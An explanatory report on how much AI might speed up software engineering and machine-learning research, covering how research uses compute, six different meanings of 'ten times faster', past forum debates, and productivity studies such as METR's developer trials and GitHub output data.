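# A tenfold speedup of software engineering and machine-learning research from AI: estimates, limits and significance

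## How machine-learning research is done and what it uses

In machine learning, a program learns from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Today's chatbots and coding assistants are built this way. The companies that make them employ researchers to find better ways of building new ones, and those researchers now use AI for a good part of the work. Some people in the field have guessed that this help could make software engineering and machine-learning research about ten times faster. How much this would speed up AI progress as a whole depends on what the research consists of and what it needs besides human labor.

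Machine-learning researchers try to improve models. A model is a very large collection of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run sets those numbers. Computers feed the model examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjust the numbers slightly to shrink the error, and repeat this many times. For a chatbot, pre-training comes first and teaches the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions, write programs or reason at length.

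### One idea from start to finish

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, drew on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers to describe research as a cycle in which they form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it, analyze the result, and repeat. For example, a researcher might suspect that the training text contains too much junk from the web and that a stricter filter would give a better model. An experiment here is a training or test run done to learn whether an idea works.

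Choosing the idea takes little dedicated time, but six of the eight interviewees called this stage extremely important, because a dull or mistaken choice wastes the work that follows. The researcher then writes the filter, builds a filtered copy of the data, adapts the training program to use it and debugs the code. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow, and one expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method.

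Training needs specialized chips that many colleagues share, so a job that is ready to run often has to wait. One of Owen's interviewees painstakingly tracked training jobs in a spreadsheet and had to consult the scheduling software's manual to submit them. In separate interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025), one researcher described a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power.

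When its turn comes, the job trains two models that differ only in whether their training text went through the new filter. A small run may need no attention, but for a large one people have to spread the work efficiently over many machines, watch for signs of failure and sometimes step in during the run (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*).

Then the researcher compares the two models. The filtered one may score slightly higher, but that may be luck. It may also do better on science questions and worse on casual conversation. A surprising result starts a smaller cycle of hypotheses (perhaps the filter deleted all the computer code) and experiments. If the gain still looks real, the researcher repeats the comparison, perhaps several times, with larger models and more data before anyone uses the filter on a model that the company plans to release. *Toward an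 O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, breaks this work down in more detail, listing over sixty tasks in six stages.

Much of this is ordinary software engineering, and the main difference is how people find out whether a change works. A programmer who changes how an online shop calculates postage runs a set of automatic checks and usually knows within minutes. The data filter can pass all such checks and still make the model worse, which nobody finds out until a model has trained on the filtered text, and that can take anywhere from an hour to several weeks.

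Research scientists tend to propose methods and interpret results, while research engineers tend to build and run the systems that test them. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* describes the engineer's role as making the company's most advanced models train reliably, efficiently and at scale. But one of Owen's interviewees said that most positions in AI combine research and engineering whatever the title, and that people who do no engineering almost always manage people who do.

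AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, now take part in most stages of machine-learning research. At OpenAI, agents write code and run experiments while people set priorities and assess the results, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The agents rarely do high-level planning. Their usefulness varies a good deal even between closely related tasks. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents working alone succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 35 percent at launching them.

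### Chips, compute and wall-clock time

The chips that train models are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, and similar designs that do a great many simple calculations at once. The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. "Compute" is the field's word for computing power, and people measure it in FLOP, in chip-hours or in money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert one into another with a formula whose first step is:

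chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on the Nvidia H800, which has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 25 percent, a small experiment of 10^18 FLOP occupies one chip for a little over an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, takes about 11 million chip-hours. That would cost about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour and take about 47 days on 10,000 chips.

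Those 47 days are wall-clock time, the time that passes between starting a run and having its result. Wall-clock time is separate from compute. An experiment that needs 1,000 chip-hours can use 1,000 chips for one hour or 10 chips for 100 hours, which is more than four days. It costs $2,000 either way. Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point, because its steps have to follow one another and the chips lose time passing results among themselves. A company can therefore run short of time while it has chips to spare, or the reverse, and the two shortages limit research in different ways.

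The largest training runs use many chips for months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Researchers test speculative ideas, such as a new data filter, on small models first, where a failure wastes little compute, and they remove most of the bugs there too. According to Forethought's interviewees, writing the code tends to be the main cost of small experiments.

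### Why a small result may not hold at large scale

Small experiments are useful only to the extent that their results hold for larger models, and sometimes they don't. For example, the filter that did best with a small model could do worse than another with a large one. A small model trains on so little of the available text that discarding nine tenths of it does no harm. A large model may use all the text that remains and then have to train on it repeatedly, when it might have learned more from new text of somewhat lower quality.

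A method can also fail on small models but work on larger ones. One researcher in the Forethought interviews gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved their much smaller predecessors, GPT-1 and GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on those might have dropped it.

A method that helps at every scale can still help more at some scales than at others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, discussed in an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, reports experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current chatbots, with an older design, the LSTM. A Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP did as well as an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much compute. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the advantage was 26-fold. Both runs are tiny by current standards, and the paper's projection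 to 10^23 FLOP extends the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond its largest experiments.

### Where AI progress comes from

Models get better for three broad reasons: companies spend more and so use more chips, the chips themselves improve, and researchers find better algorithms and data, which Epoch AI groups together as software. OpenAI's figures give some idea of the first two. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the power of the company's computing fleet rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its computing capacity rose about 17-fold. Capacity therefore roughly quadrupled each year, while power, a rough measure of the amount of hardware, tripled. The difference implies that the chips' computing capacity per watt rose by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

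Researchers put software on the same scale by using effective compute, which is the compute actually used multiplied by the software's efficiency gain. If the new filter lets a model reach a given level of ability with half the training compute, its efficiency gain is 2, so a run of 10^25 FLOP with the filter is equivalent to a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP without it.

The newsletter essay's best guess is that software multiplies effective compute by about 10 each year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. The gains from software, additional hardware and better chips multiply together, so their shares are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. With the essay's best guess and OpenAI's growth, software accounts for about 60 percent of the yearly gain in effective compute, additional hardware for 30 percent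 and better chips for under 10 percent. Software's share would fall to a third if it multiplied effective compute by only 2 a year and rise to nearly three quarters at 50.

That split is imprecise even apart from the wide range. It assumes that the compute used in training runs grows at the same rate as OpenAI's total compute, but according to the essay, models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which would raise software's share. The evidence on software is also thin, because companies seldom publish how much compute they used and most estimates leave out much of post-training. One of the more solid comparisons is between GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad exam-style test, which implies a software gain of 2 to 5 times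 a year.

A more basic problem is that software gains are hard to separate from hardware gains. If training efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would be about a million times more efficient to train than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and doesn't look very different in design. The essay suggests that much of the gain may come from better data, including text generated by other models. It also suggests that some may come from a few older inventions, such as the Transformer, that help more as training runs grow. In that case, part of what looks like new discoveries is the effect of buying more chips.

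### How companies divide their compute

AI companies divide their chips among research experiments, final training runs and inference. A final training run produces the model that a company releases, and inference is the running of finished models, mostly to serve users. The compute left for experiments, called experiment compute, matters most for finding better methods.

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 is the most detailed for a leading company. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Final training runs accounted for about $500 million, or 9.6 percent of the research and development figure. Roughly 7 percent of all compute spending therefore went to final training runs, a quarter to inference and two thirds to other research and development. That two thirds includes more than experiments,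 because it also covers generating synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released.

These numbers come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years the company had spread its research costs over. Final runs also took a low share at two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending on research compute. Denain and Wu found 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

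The split of compute between research and serving users changes from year to year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but spending on serving users grew faster and took about half of the total. Anthropic has moved toward research. Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent went to serving paying customers, and at least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its model Claude, including AI assistants for staff. The filing doesn't break down the 66 percent further, so the amount spent on experiments is unknown.

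All of these figures are shares of spending, and a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on final training. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during research because of gaps between runs, failed jobs and debugging.

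## What "ten times faster" can mean

"Ten times faster" may refer to at least six quantities, and a factor of ten in one often goes with a much smaller factor in another. For example, AI might let a company's engineers write programs ten times faster while its research speeds up much less, because the company still has the same chips to test those programs on and its researchers still need time to decide which tests are worth running.

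### Faster tasks and more code

The narrowest of these is task speedup, which is how many times faster someone finishes a given piece of work with AI than without it. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to write a small program and another hour to write the document that goes with it. In an eight-hour day, she finishes four of each. If AI cuts the programming to six minutes but doesn't speed up the documents, each pair takes 1.1 hours and she finishes a little over seven pairs a day. The task speedup for programming is 10, but her volume of output rises only 1.8-fold.

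She might respond by writing more code for each document. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, analyzed this kind of shift. In its example an engineer divides the day equally between documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and each takes an hour without AI. If AI halves the time for a pull request and she keeps the same division of the day, she goes from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests. There are three ways to work out how much AI has helped her:

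- Her old day's work took eight hours and would now take six, a speedup of 1.33.
- Her new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, a speedup of 1.5.
- The value of her work has risen by a factor somewhere between those two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, which is METR's illustrative formula, the factor is 1.41.

The first figure is too low because it leaves out what she gains by shifting toward work that AI has made faster. The second is too high because, without AI, she would not have chosen to write twice as many pull requests as documents. This ordering holds only if people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. METR notes that in practice they may not.

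The three figures diverge quickly as AI gets faster. If it lets the engineer write pull requests ten times faster, she does her old day's work 1.8 times faster and her new day's work 5.5 times faster, and the value of her work rises 3.2-fold. She now writes forty pull requests a day instead of four, but the company could get the same value without AI by employing 3.2 times as many engineers, provided they can work independently.

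Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI agents, but warns that this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that this eightfold increase would make each researcher about 2.8 times as productive if coding used to take half their time.

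The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, guessed that if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as fast, rather than ten times as fast, even though people would write only a tenth of it. His reason was that AI lets people easily generate a lot of code that is worth very little.

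### Cadillac tasks

People also use AI to do things they would never have done by hand. Tom Cunningham of METR calls some of these Cadillac tasks, meaning work that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would have taken without AI. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) gave a personal example in *Formal Uplift*. One of them began to build apps for his own use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. This would have taken him months by hand. They thought it would be a mistake to conclude that his productivity had massively increased, since he had written almost no personal software before and so can't have valued it highly. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

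A single Cadillac task can produce a tenfold task speedup while adding little value. Suppose an engineer spends 39 hours of her week on work that AI doesn't help with and one hour having AI build a dashboard that would have taken 361 hours by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 400 hours, so the task speedup is 10. But if the dashboard saves her only an hour or two of trouble, the week was worth about as much as any other. The dashboard also adds thousands of lines of code to her volume of output.

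Her choices set upper and lower limits on the dashboard's value. She never built it by hand, so it was worth less to her than 361 hours of other work. She did spend an hour on it, so it was presumably worth at least that. The tenfold figure is based on the upper limit. Kwa uses the lower limit to argue that barely useful code still has some value. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on such code, so each hour the code would have taken by hand is worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of ordinary coding. Both limits assume that people spend their time sensibly, but Kwa concedes that some may write code with AI partly because it is fun.

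A similar problem arises within what looks like one kind of task. Someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French may well finish five times faster, but METR points out that a translator's work as a whole wouldn't necessarily go five times faster, because people tend to bring AI the parts it speeds up most. Developers in an experiment by METR (2026) said they attempted different types of task when they had AI agents, so the time they saved may not match the value they gained. METR (2026) later ran a survey that asked about speed and value separately.

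### Ten times the staff or ten times the speed

Greenblatt avoids much of this by asking what a company would accept in exchange for giving up its AI. He described this approach in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), after Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview without making clear what it meant by that.

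The parallel labor speedup is the X at which the company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have X times as many staff, with the same mix of skills and knowledge as its present staff. The serial labor speedup is the X at which it would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have everyone there think and work X times faster, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Cadillac tasks have little effect on either number, because a company would give up very little to keep them.

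These trades compare value and don't describe what the company would look like afterwards. A reader of Redwood Research's essay pointed out that sped-up staff without AI would produce less code than ordinary staff with it. Writing code by hand would still take them a lot of time, so they would write less and do more of everything else.

Ten times the speed is worth more than ten times the staff because much of research has to happen in order. Suppose getting a data filter right takes ten rounds, and in each round a researcher spends a week studying the last result and writing the next version. Leaving aside for now the time the experiments take to run, one researcher needs ten weeks. Ten researchers also need about ten weeks, since nobody can write the fifth version before seeing how the fourth did. One researcher who works ten times faster needs one week.

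If the ten researchers instead spent the ten weeks on ten separate projects, the fast researcher could still finish as many in that time by doing them one after another, and could use what they learned from each project in the next. Large teams also have to divide up the work, keep their members informed and avoid duplicating ideas.

A simple formula for this loss is:

serial labor speedup = (parallel labor speedup)^λ

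Here λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the less each additional person adds. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares imaginary AI companies with 800, 4,000 and 200,000 employees. Its numbers correspond to a λ of about 0.7 between the first two sizes and 0.3 between the last two. Growing from 800 employees to 4,000 then gives about the same gain as growing from 4,000 to 200,000, a bit over threefold in each case.

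A parallel labor speedup of 10 is equivalent to a serial labor speedup of 5 if λ is 0.7, but only 2 if λ is 0.3. With λ at 0.7, a company would need about 27 times as many people to match a serial labor speedup of 10. Both values of λ are guesses for a thought experiment, so the exact figures matter less than how far apart the two speedups can be.

### From labor to research, and from research to AI progress

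Research speedup is the factor by which an organization finds better algorithms and training methods faster, given its labor and computing power together. Greenblatt reasons that if a company's staff worked ten times faster and it also had ten times the experiment compute, its research would go ten times faster. Faster staff with the same compute would achieve less than that. His rough formula is:

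research speedup = (serial labor speedup)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

With no additional compute, a serial labor speedup of 10 gives a research speedup of about 3.5. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor, which gives a research speedup between 2 and 5. The formula describes the pace of research only at a given moment and doesn't account for how discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out.

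AI progress speedup is the factor by which AI systems improve faster, counting both better methods and larger training runs. Better training methods don't speed up data center construction, so progress from larger training runs continues at about its old pace. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to scaling up the compute for training runs. With that split, a research speedup of 10 produces 20 units of progress from algorithms in the time it would normally take to produce 2, while larger runs still produce 1. The total rises from 3 units to 21, so the AI progress speedup is 7. If algorithms account for only a third of progress, the AI progress speedup is 4.

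One AI system can fit several of these descriptions at once. Suppose a system makes coding ten times faster for researchers who used to spend half their time coding, and helps with nothing else. They may produce ten times as much code, while the value of their work may rise 3.2-fold. If 3.2 is the serial labor speedup, Greenblatt's numbers imply a research speedup of 1.9 and an AI progress speedup of 1.6.

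### The 2023 dialogue

Two online discussions show how easily people switch from one of these quantities to another. The first, *AI Timelines*, was a three-hour written debate in November 2023 about when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that people could then do remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, moderated.

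Kokotajlo thought that AI was not far from something like a remote engineer who thinks ten times faster than a person, and that this would speed up research a lot even if the scientists were still human. Habryka didn't see how, because he had the impression that recent progress had come mainly from using more compute on existing designs, and faster engineers wouldn't increase the supply of chips. Kokotajlo replied that better algorithms accounted for roughly half of progress. He guessed that with such engineers his team at OpenAI, which worked on making models more capable, could go "something like 10x faster", and he thought the same was probably true of most research there.

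Erdil then argued that making AI research and development twice as fast would be at least as big a change as raising the yearly economic value of AI from $100 billion to $10 trillion. Kokotajlo answered that making AI *progress* twice as fast was easy at that point, which is a claim about a different quantity. He then clarified that by "10x faster" he had meant progress in algorithms, since the growth of compute obviously wouldn't speed up tenfold. If algorithms and compute each contribute half of progress, as he believed, making research 10 times as fast makes AI progress 5.5 times as fast.

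That answers much of Habryka's objection, which was about chips. Cotra's objection was different. She agreed that algorithms could be improved, and she described the unglamorous engineering behind each generation of models, such as handling longer inputs and spreading training over many chips without leaving them idle. But she doubted that the first system that seemed to do an OpenAI engineer's work would speed things up tenfold, because "10x is a lot". She expected a tenfold speedup eventually, after such systems had become part of people's work, improved themselves and changed how people worked.

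Cotra's objection is harder to answer, because Kokotajlo assumed that engineers working ten times faster would make research go ten times faster. Greenblatt's formula gives a research speedup of only 3.5 times, even if everyone at the company, including the scientists, works ten times faster. Kokotajlo's guess can be right only if compute matters much less than Greenblatt assumes. Kokotajlo thought so because he saw plenty of fairly easy improvements to algorithms, though he was reluctant to describe them in detail. He wrote that if he had believed AI needed much larger models, he would have expected fast engineers to use up the easy improvements and then stall until bigger computers arrived.

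### Ten times the labor input

The other discussion took place around the turn of 2025 in the comments on *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post about how to tell whether artificial general intelligence was only a few years away. Greenblatt described AI that could do the vast majority of a research engineer's job. He supposed it would make OpenAI's researchers at least as productive as if they worked ten times faster without advanced AI, and put the chance of this at some AI company by January 2027 at about 20 percent. In the terms used here, that is a serial labor speedup of 10, which does not determine how much faster research would go or AI would improve.

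A commenter called Thane took Greenblatt to mean that AI was about to speed up AI research dramatically. Thane replied that machine-learning experiments are limited far more by compute than by engineers' hours, that the results of small experiments often fail to carry over to large ones, and that AI might at most double the pace of research. Greenblatt answered that compute might be the bottleneck, though he thought this somewhat unlikely, and that his claim was only about labor. Thane accepted that this was "a meaningfully different claim" but disagreed with it too.

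This second disagreement was about what research labor consists of. Thane thought much of it is a few senior people thinking and discussing which big experiments to run. AI that handles the engineering would bring them results sooner but couldn't think for them, so it might double the productivity of a company's labor but couldn't multiply it by ten. Greenblatt thought engineering makes up most of the labor. People with relevant experience had told him that fast execution matters at least about as much as research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas to test and interpreting the results.

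Thane also argued that if engineering were the bottleneck, AI companies would already have hired enough engineers to remove it, since they had vast amounts of money. This is a reasonable argument that more staff would not help much, but it hardly applies to faster staff, because no company can hire an engineer who works ten times faster than everyone else. Greenblatt thought companies would be delighted to have engineers who worked that fast, around the clock and for almost nothing, and he stressed the value of serial speed.

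Another reader at first thought Greenblatt meant that useful insights would arrive ten times faster. After reading more closely, the reader considered employees who spend half their time writing code and half waiting for training runs. If the coding goes ten times faster, work that took 100 hours takes 55, so they get about 80 percent more done. Greenblatt thought this plausible, but added that people would rearrange their work to wait less, and that his definition allowed for this.

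The tenfold and 80 percent figures measure different things. Staff who worked ten times faster without AI would have to wait for the same training runs, so the serial labor speedup in the example is still 10. The 80 percent increase corresponds to a research speedup of 1.8.

### The six quantities

The last column of this table uses the examples worked out above.

| Quantity | What it measures | If it is 10, the quantity in the next row may be |
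|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | How many times faster people finish a given piece of work with AI than without it | 1.8, if AI helps with only half of the work |
| Volume of output | How many times more they produce of something countable, such as code | 3.2, if the rest of their work doesn't grow with it |
| Parallel labor speedup | How many times more staff the company would need to do as well without AI | 2 to 5, because many steps have to follow one another |
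| Serial labor speedup | How many times faster all staff would have to think and work to do as well without AI | 2 to 5, if experiment compute stays the same |
| Research speedup | How many times faster the company finds better algorithms and training methods | 4 to 7, because training runs don't grow any faster |
| AI progress speedup | How many times faster AI systems improve, from better methods and larger training runs together | (last row) |

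## How much faster AI makes software engineering

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming range from a slowdown to a speedup of thirtyfold or more. They differ mostly because researchers studied different kinds of work, used AI tools that kept improving, and measured different things. The early experiments used short exercises. In one, cited by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, developers needed 56 percent less time to write a very basic web server with AI, a task speedup of about 2.3. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, the effect shrank as researchers studied broader groups of people and harder tasks. For example, in a field experiment with 4,867 developers at three organizations, AI raised the number of tasks they completed each week by 26 percent.

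### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR ran an experiment to measure AI's effect on real work. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks that their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task.

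When allowed to use AI, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported the time they had spent, including time on changes that a reviewer asked for. Because they described the tasks before the coin flips, they couldn't inflate the result by splitting a task into pieces or by taking on work only because AI made it quick.

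Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), which is a task speedup of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had cut the time by 20 percent, a speedup of 1.25. Outside experts had predicted even larger cuts, with economists predicting 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

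The researchers reviewed 143 hours of screen recordings and considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, many of them specific to the setting. The participants were experts working on code they knew very well, in projects with strict standards, and only 44 percent had used Cursor before. A less experienced programmer starting a new project might have worked faster with the same tools.

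The trial had only 16 participants and used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about engineers in late 2026. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because many later figures are people's own estimates.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4 percent less for the 47 new ones. These are task speedups of 1.22 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals include a small slowdown. They run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

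METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, as the random assignment required, so those keenest on using AI did not take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept this condition. Of the developers asked, 30 to 50 percent said they left some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it, so the experiment could not record this tenfold speedup.

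Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and one that takes 20 hours. AI makes the small tasks 1.2 times faster and the large one ten times faster. If the developer submits only the small tasks, the researchers will measure a speedup of 1.2. But AI cuts the time for the whole list from 38 hours to 17, a speedup of 2.2. If the 20-hour task is a Cadillac task, though, the value of the work has risen by less than a factor of 2.2.

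The records had problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than they had a year earlier, but that its data are only weak evidence of how much more.

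The data can still show whether some people or tasks gained much more than others. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6 percent across the sample, 12 percent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. If AI made any tasks ten times faster, they were probably among those that developers kept out of the experiment.

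### Transcripts and self-reports

METR (2026) also tried a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. It collected 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read a condensed version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member spent, which it measured by counting every ten-minute period with at least one typed message.

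The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 among the seven people. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others ran little more than one. METR regards the ratios as soft upper bounds because they cover only work that people chose to give to Claude Code, including Cadillac tasks. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, work the person would have skipped without AI made up about 47 percent of the estimated time. The model also tended to estimate longer times than people did for the same tasks.

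Several staff members guessed how much AI had sped up their work on a few days, and every guess was lower than the ratio METR had calculated. People's guesses in the 2025 trial were too high, but that trial compared them with timed work rather than, as here, with a model's estimate, which is probably too high itself.

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, among them 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. One question was about speed, and the median answer was that AI made people's tasks go 3 times faster. Three other questions were about value:

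- how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI
- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median gains in value were between 1.4 and 2. Answers to the question about copies weren't clearly higher than answers to the one about time, though METR had expected them to be because dividing work among people makes it less efficient. Respondents may have answered both from a general sense of how much AI helps. They also estimated their gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed developers down, though the people and the work were different.

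There are other reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, so the sample may overrepresent people who benefit a lot from AI. METR's staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the gap found earlier between what people believed and what was measured.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive quantity of work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in volume than in value. Two others made claims that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do, and the last two gave too little detail to judge.

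### Much more code, slightly more software

Researchers can measure engineers' output from the records of companies and code-sharing sites instead of relying on memory. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's similar Copilot CLI in the week of January 5, 2026. They used the records of colleagues who had neither tool to predict how much these engineers would have produced without the tools. Over the next 16 weeks, the engineers merged 24 percent more pull requests, or proposed code changes, into the shared code than predicted (interval 14.5 to 33.7 percent).

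The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In weeks when engineers used the tools on five or more days, they merged 50 percent more than in weeks when they didn't use them. Heavier use wouldn't necessarily help everyone by 50 percent, because a week full of easy coding gives people both more reason to use an agent and more to merge.

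The 24 percent estimate leaves out part of AI's effect, because these engineers already had AI in their code editors. It could also be too high, if the people who took up the new tools first were about to become more productive anyway. That explanation is less likely because Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no gain when they reran the analysis with a false starting date in October 2025. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI tools.

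In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured their output at each stage, from lines of code to finished releases. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many who seemed not to use AI by the time that developer adopted the tool may have been using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of AI autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

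| What developers produce | Increase with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Files changed | 3.9-fold |
| Commits (bundles of related changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases (packaged versions of a program) | 1.3-fold |

By volume of code, these developers are well past tenfold. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer is a figure of the same kind. But they put out only 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the work that people still do at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This is a number for how readily one input can replace another, and 0 would mean not at all. If code and effort have equal weight and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25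 corresponds to:

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

Ten times as much code with the same human effort then raises output only 1.26-fold, and unlimited code would barely raise it further. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the full model has several such stages in a row.

A count of releases doesn't capture improvements in what each release contains, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. Developers published more new apps from mid-2025, especially on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't rise on any of the four. These figures leave out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of what engineers at AI companies build for researchers.

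### Days with more than a day's work

Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. For every merged pull request, three language models estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to produce the same change without AI, and Epoch AI took the middle estimate. It spread those hours over the days people worked on the change and added up each contributor's hours for each day.

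In the second quarter of 2025, 2 percent of the days contained at least 24 hours of such work, more than anyone could do by hand in a day. A year later, 8 percent did. The 2 percent represents about two of only 101 days, but the share was similarly low, at around 1 percent, in each of the next two quarters, which have more data.

Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time that AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently. The three models ranked the changes by size in much the same order, but their estimates of how long the changes would take differed. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

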